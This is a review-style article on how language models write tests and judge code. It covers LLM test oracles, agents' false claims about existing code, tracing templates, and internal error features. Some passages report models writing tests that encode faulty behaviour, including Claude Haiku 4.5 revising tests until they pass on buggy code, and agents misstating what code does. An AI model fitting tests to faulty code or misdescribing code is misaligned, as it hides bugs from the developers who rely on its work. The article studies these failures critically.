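assert count_positive([0, 3, -1]) == 2
```

The faulty function passes the test. If someone later changes `>=` to `>`, the function returns 1 and the test fails, so the correction looks like a mistake.

Developers use recorded answers in regression testing to find out whether a change has broken code that used to work. EvoSuite, which generates Java tests without a language model, records the code's current behaviour as the expected result. A language model could do better by working out the code's purpose from names and comments. It could also copy the code's behaviour into the test as EvoSuite does, treating C(x) as S(x), which is the reverse of reading for intent.

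The two habits have opposite effects here. A model that always read code for its intent would write a test that expects 1 from `count_positive`, even if asked for a test that passes, because it would predict that the function returns 1. The test would fail and expose the bug.

### Is the assertion right, or does it only match the code?

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024; current version October 2026) examines which of the two behaviours models follow. The researchers took tests from 24 Java projects and showed each model a method, the beginning of a test, and an assertion about the result. The model had to judge in one word whether the assertion was correct. The assertion could be right or wrong, and the method could be correct or contain a seeded fault, which gives four cases. If a model judges by the method's purpose, a seeded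 fault should not change its verdict on a right assertion.

The table gives the share of correct verdicts when the prompt also contained the method's documentation comment and the whole class.

| Model | Right assertion, correct code | Right assertion, faulty code | Wrong assertion, correct code | Wrong assertion, faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 37% | 62% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 47% | 66% | 78% |
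| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% | 81% | 96% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 65% | not reported | not reported |

Every model rejected more correct assertions when the code was faulty. The increase was largest for GPT-5 mini, the only reasoning model, so better reasoning did not reduce dependence on the code. It may even have increased that dependence, since a model that traces the code accurately is more likely to detect a mismatch between the assertion and the code.

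In one case, a method should have returned the largest possible integer by default, and the assertion checked for that value. The model rejected the assertion, explaining that the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code.

But the averages are weaker evidence than this example. When the code was faulty, the four older models also rejected more *wrong* assertions, and in most settings this increase was larger than the one for correct assertions. A model that becomes more likely to answer "incorrect" whenever something looks odd would produce both increases without treating the code as a specification. Some rejections also had nothing to do with the value, because the model said the assertion would hold but was too weak to test anything.

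The wording of the question also matters. The prompt asked whether the assertion was correct given the preceding material, which included the code, so a model could fairly have taken it to mean "will this test pass?" GPT-4o mini's answers changed little when the researchers warned it that the code might be buggy, or when they had it summarize the method first.

The experiment omits the most dangerous case, a wrong assertion that matches what the faulty code returns, such as 2 for `count_positive`. A model had written the experiment's wrong assertions for correct code, and they had failed on that code, so they would rarely match the faulty code's output.

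### Comments, names and EvoSuite

With a documentation comment stating the code's purpose, the models accepted between 1 and 5 percentage points more of the right assertions on faulty code. They gained about as much on correct code, so the comment hardly reduced the influence of the fault. Adding the whole class widened the gap between correct and faulty code for three of the five models, mainly because they did better on correct code.

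To measure the effect of names, the researchers used 1,000 developer-written tests from a collection of recent Java bugs. One test was named `shouldThrowForExistingPath`, which indicates that an error should occur. They renamed it `test0`, in EvoSuite's style, and replaced variable names such as `path` with `var0`. With both changes, accuracy fell in every setting, by 2 to 15 percentage points. GPT-4o mini dropped from 62.5% to 47.1% with the fullest prompt, and Codestral from 88.6% to 84.9%. Changing only the test names had a smaller and less consistent effect.

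Informative names in a test therefore seem to help models recognize the expected result. But the published accuracies combine faulty and correct code, so the names may just have made the test easier to follow, as they do in execution prediction. The researchers also didn't change the names in the code under test, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would write 1 more often for `count_positive` than for the same function named `f`.

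When the models had to write an assertion themselves, 49% to 77% of their first attempts compiled and passed. That is higher than their accuracy as judges in most settings, but the code in this part was always correct. Its intended and actual behaviour were the same, so a model could have based a passing assertion on either.

The comparison with EvoSuite also does not show that model-written tests can find a fault that was already in the code when the model wrote the test. The researchers kept tests with at least one model-written assertion that passed on the correct program, then seeded new faults and counted how many the tests caught. The models' assertions caught 18% to 21% of the faults and EvoSuite's caught 17% to 20%, with the models slightly ahead in 11 of 12 settings. The models could supply up to five assertions per test, and the researchers acknowledge that more assertions can raise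 the score. The result suggests that model-written tests are at least as good as EvoSuite's at catching faults introduced later.

### What happens when the model sees the faulty code

Withholding faulty code is a direct way to measure its influence. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, write tests for faulty solutions to Python problems. Models had also written the solutions. To select subtle faults, the researchers kept the faulty solution to each problem that failed the fewest reference tests. A test counted as detecting the fault only if the faulty program failed it and the correct one passed.

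Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults. When the model was also given the faulty code, detection fell by 9 to 18 points, depending on the model. Also removing the description lowered detection by only another 2 points on average, a difference that was not statistically significant for any model. The models seem to have made little use of the description once they had the code.

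The researchers also counted how often a test called the program on an error-revealing input, whatever result it expected. Tests written from the description often did this least, yet they detected the most faults. A lack of suitable inputs, one of the rival causes of a missed defect, is therefore not the main reason that tests written with the code in view missed faults. Those tests reached the fault but expected the wrong result. The count does not show that this wrong result was always the faulty program's own output, because a test that expected 3 from `count_positive` would be counted the same way as one that expected 2.

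Asking the model to reason step by step, summarize the code first, or check its own tests did not close the gap. The tests also detected fewer faults when the code appeared only as the model's earlier reply in the conversation, as happens when a programmer asks an assistant for a function and then for its tests. Even deliberately vague task descriptions led to better tests than the code did. On one set of problems, tests written from these descriptions had a fault detection rate 11 to 14 points higher than tests written with the code and the full description.

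Older results look much less one-sided. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 11 models correct or incorrect code, with or without a description. With a description and correct code, 73.9% of the tests were valid, meaning that the correct program passed them, but only 47.1% were valid when the code was incorrect. Even so, GPT-4 often found the fault when it saw only the faulty program, writing a valid test that the program failed in 44 to 65% of cases, depending on the problem set. With the description added, it did so in 79 to 93% of cases.

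GPT-4 must have worked out the program's purpose from the faulty code, or remembered it, since the problems are public. Copying the program's output would not have produced those tests. How the faults were chosen probably explains much of the difference from the 2026 study. Huang and colleagues picked incorrect solutions at random, and some of these may have been wrong on almost every input. Code that plainly does nothing sensible gives a model good reason to rely on the likely purpose instead, whereas code with a subtle fault does not.

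### Tests that keep a fault in place

These experiments used single functions or methods. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis studied large projects instead in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (October 2026). They took 145 changes that developers had merged into SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries, and seeded faults into the changed code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that at least one model-written test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the code before the change, the faulty code after it and the differences between them, and wrote a test for the changed lines.

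| Outcome | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The first row contains tests like the one that expects 2 from `count_positive`. In SciPy, one seeded fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with the default settings raised an error. The generated test asserted that this call should raise an error.

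Tests that protected a fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed one, but the ratio is weak evidence of how the model read the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 could run each test and revise it up to six times, and it was supposed to continue until the test passed on the faulty code. If the model had started with the right expected value, the test would have failed and the procedure would have pushed the model to change that value. The few tests in the second row still failed when the attempts ran out, and an ordinary test generator would have discarded them. Charoosaei and colleagues say that requiring tests to pass contributes to the gap, and they suggest treating a failing test as a sign of a possible bug in the code.

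The practical risk remains, because many test generators work this way. The researchers followed the fault-protecting tests through later changes to the projects, and between 83% and 91% still protected their fault at the end. This would be expected while the faulty code stays unchanged, since a test can't correct itself. More worryingly, the developers' own tests caught only 6% of the protected faults at any later point in Qiskit and 8% in pandas, compared with 36% in SciPy.

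### When models write the intended result instead

The evidence for the opposite habit comes from *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (Haroon, Khan and Gulzar, 2026). They made one-line changes that altered the behaviour of working Java and Python programs, then asked eight models to write tests without giving them a description or the original code. They asked for tests that would pass on the code provided, so the correct expected values were those the altered program returned.

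One program printed the number of different strings in a list. The researchers changed a loop so that it ignored the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and expected the output 10, but the altered program printed 9. The variable names, such as `goods1` and `count`, did not describe the program's purpose, so GPT-5.2 must have recognized it from the structure of the code or from memory.

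Of 119,163 tests for altered programs, 23,977 failed, and 99% of those passed on the original program and ran the changed line. Ordinary tracing errors would be unlikely to match the original's behaviour this often, so the failures are good evidence that models sometimes read code for its intent while writing tests. However, the 99% covers only the failures, and about four in five tests passed. Some of those must have used inputs that the change did not affect, and in others the model followed the altered code, but the paper does not report how many of each.

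Haroon, Khan and Gulzar attribute the failures to memorized programs. They also kept only programs that passed every test in the model's first set, so the models handled these programs well. That may be why the models reverted to the original behaviour here, whereas the models in *On the risk of coding before testing* tended to follow the code. The faults in that study came from failed attempts at a problem, and the prompt did not ask for the code's current behaviour.

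Detection falls by about half when models are shown faulty code, so they can't always be reading for intent. If they were, they would write the intended result anyway. Models probably miss some defects because they treat the code as its own specification. Improving only their tracing would not prevent these misses and might add to them, as GPT-5 mini's large drop suggests.

An older technique uses the models' ability to infer a faulty program's purpose. In *Nuances are the Key*, Li, Zong and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT correctly described the intention of 91.0% of the faulty programs in QuixBugs, but produced a correct bug-exposing test only 28.8% of the time when asked for one directly. They then had ChatGPT state the intention, write two new programs from that statement, and suggest test inputs. When the two new programs gave the same output for an input and the original gave a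 different one, the shared output became the test's expected result. This raised the success rate to 75.0%, and the method wrongly reported a bug in only 5.0% of the correct programs.

For `count_positive`, both new programs would probably return 1 on [0, 3, -1], so the original's 2 would stand out. The comparison doesn't need a model to notice the `>=`, because a computer runs all three programs. It fails if both new programs repeat the original's mistake, for instance because ChatGPT's statement of the intention counted zero as positive.

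## Coding agents' claims about existing code

In most of the test-writing experiments, the prompt contained the code to be tested. A coding agent in a real project has to find the relevant code itself and decide what it does before editing the project. If it is wrong about the existing code, its patch (the set of edits it submits) can fail even though every new line looks sensible.

*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents wrote about a project with the project itself. Roughly one in seven claims about existing code appeared to be false, and some of these led to defects in the patches.

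### False claims in 400 runs

The researchers ran two Qwen reasoning models (Qwen3.6-27B and the newer Qwen3.8-27B) and two from DeepSeek (DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. They used open models because commercial providers usually hide the reasoning their models write between actions. GPT-5.6 Luna then extracted 76,537 claims from the four models' reasoning. These included only claims that could be checked against the original code, the task description or library documentation, and excluded claims about the agent's own edits.

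| Type of claim | Share of all claims | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|
| How the existing code behaves | 43.9% | 13.5% |
| Where the existing code falls short of the task | 2.3% | at least 10.2% for every model |
| What the task requires | 31.9% | 5.5% |
| That a certain mechanism will meet a requirement | 22.0% | 14.7% |

A second agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna judged each claim. It worked in a fresh copy of the original project, where it could read code, run tests and look up documentation, and it had to cite evidence for its verdicts. It did not see the finished patch and was not told whether it had passed. The agent refuted 11.2% of the claims. Two of the researchers checked 896 of the refutations by hand and agreed with 86.3%, which lowers the overall rate to 9.6%. If the agent was equally reliable for every type of claim, the rate for claims about existing code falls from 13.5% to about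 12%. These estimates are low because nobody searched for false claims the agent had missed.

The most common mistake, a third of the agents' confirmed false claims, was to misstate what existing code does. Only 11.3% of the false claims referred to a wrong or nonexistent object, such as a misspelled field.

The newer model, Qwen3.8, completed 61 tasks to Qwen3.6's 44, but the checking agent refuted 12.0% of its claims, compared with 9.8% of Qwen3.6's. Most of the increase came from a shift toward claims about existing code, which are harder to get right than claims about the task description. Qwen3.8 made more than three times as many claims about existing code as Qwen3.6.

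### Names, conventions and wishes

In one task on Navidrome, a music server, DeepSeek-V3.2 treated the `isWritable` check as if it guarded every update to a playlist. The check guards only changes to the tracks, so the agent's patch still let other users overwrite a public playlist's metadata.

The name `isWritable` could easily have suggested this, since it sounds like a check on whether a user may change the playlist at all. The purpose of an access check suggests the same thing. Wang and colleagues mention no misleading comment, and they don't report what the agent had read before it made the assumption, so the example can't show whether the name or the purpose misled it.

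In a second case, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a `validate` method to the Redis cache settings of a program called Flipt. It claimed that the existing loader would call the method, and gave as its reason that the settings now had one. The loader validates only the top-level sections of the configuration, so it never calls the new method, and the program accepts invalid settings that it should reject. The agent inferred the loader's behaviour from the method's name, although it had written the method itself and was relying on a convention about such names.

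It is unclear whether either case is an example of reading for intent. The loader and the playlist check may work as intended, in which case the agent was wrong about both the intended and the actual behaviour. The mistakes resemble those of the models that misread working code that had a misleading name.

A third case fits the definition better, because the agent reported wanted behaviour as existing behaviour. It claimed that the existing code already handled every numbered email field (`ITEM1.EMAIL`, `ITEM2.EMAIL` and so on), when the code handled only the first two. The patch was wrong as a result, so the task evidently required the other fields too.

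The study does not show how common such cases are. Wang and colleagues sorted the false claims by type of error, such as misstating a fact or overgeneralizing, and did not investigate why models make them, leaving that to later work. Their data are public, so someone could count how many of the false claims about existing code match a name, a comment or the task description.

### From a false claim to a wrong patch

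The agents failed in 188 of the 400 runs. For each failure, one of the researchers wrote the edits that would make the patch correct, then searched the agent's reasoning for false claims related to the defects. This search found 182 false claims across 127 runs. Of these claims, 69 were about existing code, 61 about the requirements, 50 about the proposed mechanism and 2 about a shortfall in the existing code. False claims about existing code therefore contributed to at most 37% of the failed patches.

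The agents made fewer mistakes about requirements, but those mistakes did almost as much damage. In NodeBB, a forum program, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. It guessed that tag matching should be case-sensitive, adding only "Probably exact." NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`.

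Most false claims had no such effect. Of the 212 successful runs, 205 contained at least one false claim. In the failed runs, the researchers linked only about one in 26 false claims to a defect. Sometimes the agent discovered its mistake later by reading more code or running a check. In other cases, the patch did not depend on the claim.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the 182 claims had caused the defects by replaying each run until just before submission and sending the agent a message correcting one claim. The agent then fixed the linked defect in 162 cases (89.0%), usually with a small edit. Only 21 of these replays completed the whole task, partly because many patches had other defects.

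Wang and colleagues regard this as confirmation that the claims caused the defects, but a correction also gives the agent a strong hint about what is wrong with its patch. An agent that learns that `isWritable` protects only the tracks has almost been told where the defect is, and would probably fix it even if the false claim had played no part in creating it. A fairer test would include messages that point out the defect without correcting the claim. Correcting the claim at the point where the agent made it would be more direct, but the researchers decided against this because the resulting patch might differ too much from the original to compare.

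### A template that asks for evidence

If false beliefs about code cause errors, making an agent establish what the code does should prevent some of them. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tried this with a prompt template, a method they call semi-formal reasoning. Their agents could search and read a project but could not run its code. For fault localization, the template has four steps:

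1. State as premises what the failing test does and what it expects.
2. Follow the calls from the test into the project, and record the file, line and behaviour of each important function.
3. Claim that a particular line produces a behaviour that contradicts a particular premise.
4. Rank the suspected lines, citing a claim from step 3 for each.

For `count_positive`, the premise would be that the test calls the function with [0, 3, -1] and expects 1. The trace would show that 0 satisfies `x >= 0` and raises the count. The claim would be that this comparison contradicts the premise, and the comparison would then rank first. An agent that reads for intent can still go wrong, but only by writing a false trace.

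The template for comparing two patches defines them as equivalent if every relevant test gives the same result with both. The agent predicts each test's result under each patch and justifies the prediction with a trace. It must then either name a test whose result differs between the patches or explain why there is none. For questions about code, the agent fills in a table of the functions it has read, follows the important variables, and looks for evidence for the opposite answer.

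Ugare and Chandra overstate the template's effect when they write that the agent "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims", because the template is only part of the prompt and no program checks the answers. In their error analysis, they found agents that left traces unfinished or guessed what a library function did from its name.

### Two functions called `format`

The agent without the template was misled by a name in one pair of patches. Both patches were meant to make Django, a Python web framework, print the last two digits of a year before 1000.

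```
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]     # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)        # patch 2
```

For the year 476, patch 2 returns '76'. Patch 1 calls `format` on the year and takes the last two characters of the result. Python's built-in `format` would turn 476 into '0476', which also gives '76', so the ordinary agent judged the patches equivalent. But the file that the patches modify defines its own `format`, which expects a date. When patch 1 passes it the number 476, the program stops with an error.

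With the template, the agent searched for the definition of `format`, found the local one and concluded that the patches were not equivalent. The familiar name and the patches' shared purpose had both wrongly suggested that they were. Looking up the definition corrected the error, so a one-line instruction to look up every function might have worked as well as the whole template.

### How much the template helped

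The table compares agents with and without the template. For localization, an answer counts as correct if the model's first five suggestions cover every place the developers changed.

| Task | Model | Without template | With template | Average steps, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 patch pairs chosen to be difficult | Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% | 10.1 and 28.2 |
| 200 agent-written patches against a reference | Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% | 19.7 and 37.8 |
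| 200 agent-written patches against a reference | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% | 20.7 and 43.2 |
| 15 questions about code | Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% | 10.8 and 19.7 |
| 15 questions about code | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% | 17.6 and 25.3 |
| 43 Defects4J bugs with little code to read | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 72.1% | not reported |
| 90 Defects4J bugs | Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% | not reported |
| 90 Defects4J bugs | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% | not reported |

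The 12-point gain in localization is only five more bugs out of 43. On the larger set, the gain is four out of 90, and Sonnet 4.5 located one fewer. There were only 15 questions about code, and two other models graded the answers. The results on patches are more reliable.

An agent that judges patches by their purpose should tend to call different patches equivalent, because both patches in a pair attempt the same fix. The published percentages for the difficult pairs are consistent with 70 pairs that differ and 100 that are equivalent. With the template, Opus 4.5 recognized 58 of the 70 differences instead of 55, and 93 of the 100 equivalences instead of 78. Most of the gain therefore came from reporting fewer differences that did not affect the tests. Mistakes like the one in the `format` example, where the agent calls different patches equivalent, became only slightly less common.

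A longer trace can also support a wrong answer. One question was whether a program needed a check for a missing directory. The agent used the template to trace five functions, found a case where the directory could be missing, and concluded that the check was necessary. It had not noticed that code further on already handled that case.

### Tracing or extra effort?

Where Ugare and Chandra report step counts, agents took 1.4 to 2.8 times as many steps with the template as without it. Agents that take more steps read more files and write more text, and the template also adds a fixed structure and a search for counterexamples. Any of these could raise accuracy without better tracing. The study lacks a fair control, which would be a second template that requires equally many steps and equally long answers but no traces. Such a template could, for example, ask the agent to summarize every file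 it opens and restate the task.

Some results suggest that effort is not the whole explanation. On the 200 agent-written patches, Opus 4.5 was right 87.5% of the time when it answered in a single reply with the modified files in the prompt, and 87.0% when it explored the project for about 20 steps without the template. On a small set of Defects4J bugs, the researchers supplied all the code at once, which removed any advantage from extra searching. The template still raised accuracy from 55.6% to 63.9%, though this seems to be a difference of only three bugs.

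Longer reasoning alone may stop helping quite early. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) reports that on CRUXEval's short functions, Qwen models got most of the benefit of reasoning from the first few thousand tokens. Reasoning about large projects may take more tokens.

*Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) gives an example of a control for length, although it concerns training rather than prompts and did not test coding agents. The researchers trained one model on reasoning that contained short summaries of results, and another on the same text with each summary replaced by a meaningless symbol repeated to the same length. Both models beat the baseline, but the one trained on real summaries improved more, so the content mattered as well as the length.

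In *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closest to an equal-effort comparison for coding agents. They first examined 7,955 existing runs and found reasoning about execution in 67% of them, a much larger share than the keyword search in *CodeMind* had found. Agents completed the task in 69.8% of runs with such reasoning and 50.8% of runs without it. Easier tasks don't explain the difference, because agents reasoned about execution more often on harder ones. But the figures combine different agents and models, and the better ones may trace execution more often.

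The researchers then built DeskCheck, a system that makes agents trace code at every stage: while locating the cause, after writing a patch, when comparing the patch with the requirements, and before writing tests. On 731 tasks, it improved the completion rate by 6.29 to 10.53% over two widely used agent systems while using 7.6% more tokens on average. So few extra tokens are unlikely to explain the improvement. But DeskCheck also divides the work into stages and lists the requirements, so the improvement can't all be attributed to tracing.

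In *Agentic Interpretation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of structure from the effect of content. In their system, a conventional program stores each finding the agent submits, shows it which questions are still open, and doesn't accept a verdict until the agent has supplied the required evidence. When they kept this system but replaced their own template with Ugare and Chandra's, most of the improvement in fault localization remained. A lasting record of findings therefore seems to matter more for localization than the exact questions in the template. Most of the improvement in judging patches came from the new questions and the rules for accepting a verdict.

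The program can check that a line the agent cites exists, but not that the agent described it correctly. Most of the false claims that Wang and colleagues found were about real functions and files, so a citation check alone would miss them. Running the code can expose some of these claims, as it did in the localization experiments.

### Working out the behaviour first

Reading by stepwise abstraction, a method for human reviewers, addresses reading for intent more directly. The reader works out what each small part of a program does, combines these into a description of the whole, and only then compares that description with the specification. A reader of `count_positive` would write "counts the numbers that are zero or more" before consulting the comment. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) had 32 professional programmers use this method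 and two kinds of testing on programs without comments. The programmers found on average 1.24 more faults per program with stepwise abstraction than with testing. Basili (1997), in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies*, recalls that earlier experiments, in which people read code without a set method, had found little difference between reading and testing. This suggests that the method helps, but Basili and Selby had no group that read without it. Their readers also received the specification together with the code, so they could have looked at it first.

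Ugare and Chandra's localization template uses the opposite order. The agent writes down what the test expects before it traces the code, so it may carry the expected value into the trace. Researchers could test this by having the agent trace the code on the test's input before it sees the expected result. This would take about the same amount of work, so it would also answer the objection about effort.

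## Signals of code errors inside language models

Tracing templates and stepwise abstraction should help a reader who hasn't worked out what the code does. They may help less when a model has already detected the fault but still answers as if the code were correct. If a model predicts that the buggy `count_positive` returns 1 on [0, 3, -1], it may have missed the bug, or it may have detected the bug without using that information in its answer.

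The answer is the same either way, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activity. That activity will always contain some trace of the bug, because `>=` and `>` are different symbols and produce different activity. But the model has registered the bug only if the activity also marks the comparison as wrong for this function or reflects the fact that the function counts zeros.

If a model misses bugs because it doesn't register them, it has to read code better. If it registers them but doesn't use the information, a separate program could monitor its internal activity and report the bugs.

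### Improbable lines of code

Language models predict text, so a line to which a model assigns low probability may be a mistake. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) tested this idea using 8,296 bug fixes from 10 Java projects. Its model, far simpler than today's, estimated the probability of each token (a word or symbol) from a few neighbouring tokens and from patterns in the same file.

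The researchers measured the improbability of a line in bits per token:

improbability = −(1/N) × log₂ P

Here N is the number of tokens in the line and P is the probability the model gives to the whole line. One extra bit means the tokens are, on average, half as likely. In fixes that removed at most two lines, the buggy lines were about 1.7 bits less probable than other code, and the corrected lines were about 1.6 bits more probable than the buggy ones. When the researchers included fixes that removed up to 30 lines, the first difference shrank to about 0.8 bits. They suggest that larger fixes also remove lines only indirectly connected with the mistake.

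Expectations about normal code can expose a defect or hide it. One bug in the networking library Netty was a call to `setSuccess` in a file that had used `trySuccess` three times. The buggy line's improbability was 5.96 bits, and the corrected line's was 1.34. In another case, a developer copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The project already contained the copied line, so it looked normal, and the correction was 5.75 bits more improbable than the bug.

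Improbability alone was a weak guide to bugs. Ray and colleagues found that inspecting the most improbable 5% of lines worked only 17% better than inspecting lines at random. When they adjusted the scores for the type of statement and how often that type had been buggy before, the method worked more than twice as well as chance.

This model would probably miss the bug in `count_positive`, because `if x >= 0:` is an ordinary line of code and the model can't relate it to the comment. A modern language model can relate the two, so after reading "Count the positive elements" it may well assign a higher probability to `>` than to `>=`. That expectation of the intended code could help it notice that the actual code differs.

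### Wrong programs that look more probable

Bugs written by language models can reverse this pattern, so that a model assigns a higher probability to wrong code than to correct code. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on sets of four programs for the same task, only one of which was correct. On BigCodeBench, a collection of tasks that use many Python libraries, the models assigned the correct program the highest probability only 5 to 6% of the time, compared with 27.5% for random choice. The wrong programs came from other language models and the correct one from the benchmark, so the wrong ones probably looked more like code the tested models would write.

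The researchers then looked for a better signal in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token before producing its output. They gave a model pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same tasks, subtracted one hidden state from the other in each pair, and found the direction in which these differences varied most. They scored each new program by how far its hidden state extended in that direction and took the program with the highest score as the model's choice.

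The table compares this method with using the probability of the code and with asking the model. The result for asking the model is the better of two prompts, one with a seven-step scale and one with a true-or-false answer.

| Model | BigCodeBench, probability | BigCodeBench, asked | BigCodeBench, hidden states | HumanEval, probability | HumanEval, asked | HumanEval, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
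| Mistral 7B | 5.7% | 28.9% | 51.1% | 21.3% | 40.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.0% | 41.1% | 54.4% | 36.8% | 7.0% | 60.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.8% | 24.7% | 50.3% | 21.3% | 28.9% | 41.4% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 6.4% | 27.3% | 56.3% | 36.5% | 31.0% | 44.0% |

These results seem to show that the models register bugs but don't use that information. The gap may be misleading, though, because the models had to rate each program without written reasoning. Qwen's 7.0% is also so far below chance that its ratings can't be a fair measure of what it could conclude about the code.

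The hidden states may also reflect something other than correctness. The correct program always came from the benchmark and the wrong ones from models, so a direction that captured differences in style would also beat chance. A second experiment partly avoids this problem because the researchers ranked programs sampled from a model against each other. On BigCodeBench, the best version of their ranking improved the success rate by an average of 51.1%, compared with 32.5% for a random pick.

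*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, compared ways of extracting the signal. On BigCodeBench, the best method averaged the hidden states over the whole program instead of using only the last token, and it chose the correct program 71 to 77% of the time. When the researchers found the direction using model-generated tasks, the same method scored only 16 to 28%, although a general signal of correctness would be expected to carry over better.

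They also tried pairs of programs that differed only by a seeded fault, which removes most differences in style. On BigCodeBench, a direction found from these pairs separated faulty programs from correct ones with high accuracy. The hidden states therefore contain information about small faults, at least when the prompt includes the task. But the direction didn't help choose among the original four programs. It may have captured how odd some seeded faults look, such as a condition replaced by `True`, more than whether a program fails to do the task.

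Hidden states can also help locate a fault. In *Where's the Bug?*, Stein, Wayne and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, called a probe, to distinguish buggy code from clean code using the hidden states of unmodified Llama models. They trained it without labels for the faulty lines and took the line it weighted most heavily as its answer. With an 11-billion-parameter Llama, the probe ranked a faulty line first in 33.4% of Defects4J samples, compared with 24.9% for GPT-4o when prompted directly and 14.4% for random choice. The probe did better than the underlying Llama model at every size tested, though the gap shrank as the models grew.

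This result doesn't show that Llama itself had located the bugs, because the probe learned from hundreds of labelled examples and may have combined information that Llama never combined. The probe's lead was also smaller on 437 newer bugs, at 24.6% against 21.5% for the best prompted model.

### A feature for code errors

A probe shows that information is present, but the model's answer may not depend on it. To test whether it does, an experimenter has to change the model's internal activity and see whether the answer changes. This experiment gives stronger evidence than a correlation because the code and the question stay the same, so only the change in activity can explain a consistent change in the answer.

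For such an experiment, researchers need to know which part of the activity to change. A single number in a hidden state usually has no clear meaning, because the model uses the same numbers for many different concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that splits this activity into features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. It approximates a hidden state h as a sum:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

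Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, each f is that feature's strength at that point in the text, and b is a constant. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce h accurately while keeping most of the strengths at zero. They can then read a feature's strength, or set it to a different value and continue running the model.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this method on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One of the about one million features in their smallest autoencoder became active at a misspelled variable, `rihgt`, in a Python function for adding two numbers. It also responded to similar mistakes in C and Scheme, to division by zero and to invalid inputs, but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English. The researchers concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of code errors.

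When the researchers raised the feature to a high value on code without a bug, Claude invented an error message. When they suppressed it on code with a bug, Claude predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. If the prompt also ended with a marker for a new line of code, suppressing the feature led Claude to rewrite the code without the bug, although the researchers call this result delicate because it depends on details of the prompt.

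The experiment shows that Claude used an internal error signal to predict output, and that interfering with the signal can produce the same answers as reading for intent. It doesn't show that ordinary cases of reading for intent start with a weak signal. The researchers suppressed the error feature by setting it to a large negative value, but the autoencoder never gives a feature a strength below zero in normal use. Besides removing the warning, this might push the model towards treating the code as correct.

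The known examples are also few, and most involve code that would crash or clearly can't work, whereas `count_positive` runs normally and returns a plausible number. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other features represent other kinds of errors, so this feature might not respond to the `>=`. They illustrate the effects with individual prompts and don't report a success rate.

Another feature in the same model represents addition. It became active on a function named `bar` when `bar` added numbers or called another function that did, but not when `bar` multiplied them. Activating this feature on code that involved no addition made Claude behave as if it had to execute an addition. An internal representation of what a function does can therefore override the code when the model predicts the code's output.

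Since `bar` suggests no purpose, Claude had to get the function's behaviour from its definition. A more revealing test would use a function named `add` that multiplies. If the addition feature became active and Claude answered with the sum, suppressing the feature should make Claude answer with the product instead. This result would show that a misleading name can affect the answer through a representation researchers can measure.

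### Features that predict correct code

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) looks for features related to correctness in Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. Tahimic and Cheng had the model write solutions to simple Python problems and tested the results. They measured the features at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. A feature that predicts failure at that point may reflect how hard the problem is, but it can't be a response to a bug in the model's solution.

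The best feature for predicting incorrect solutions had an F1 score of 0.821, which the researchers describe as reliable. But Gemma solved only 29.9% of the problems, so predicting failure every time would give an F1 score of 0.824. The feature's AUROC, a measure that doesn't reward such a guess, was only about 0.6. Given one failed and one successful solution chosen at random, the feature scored the failed one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

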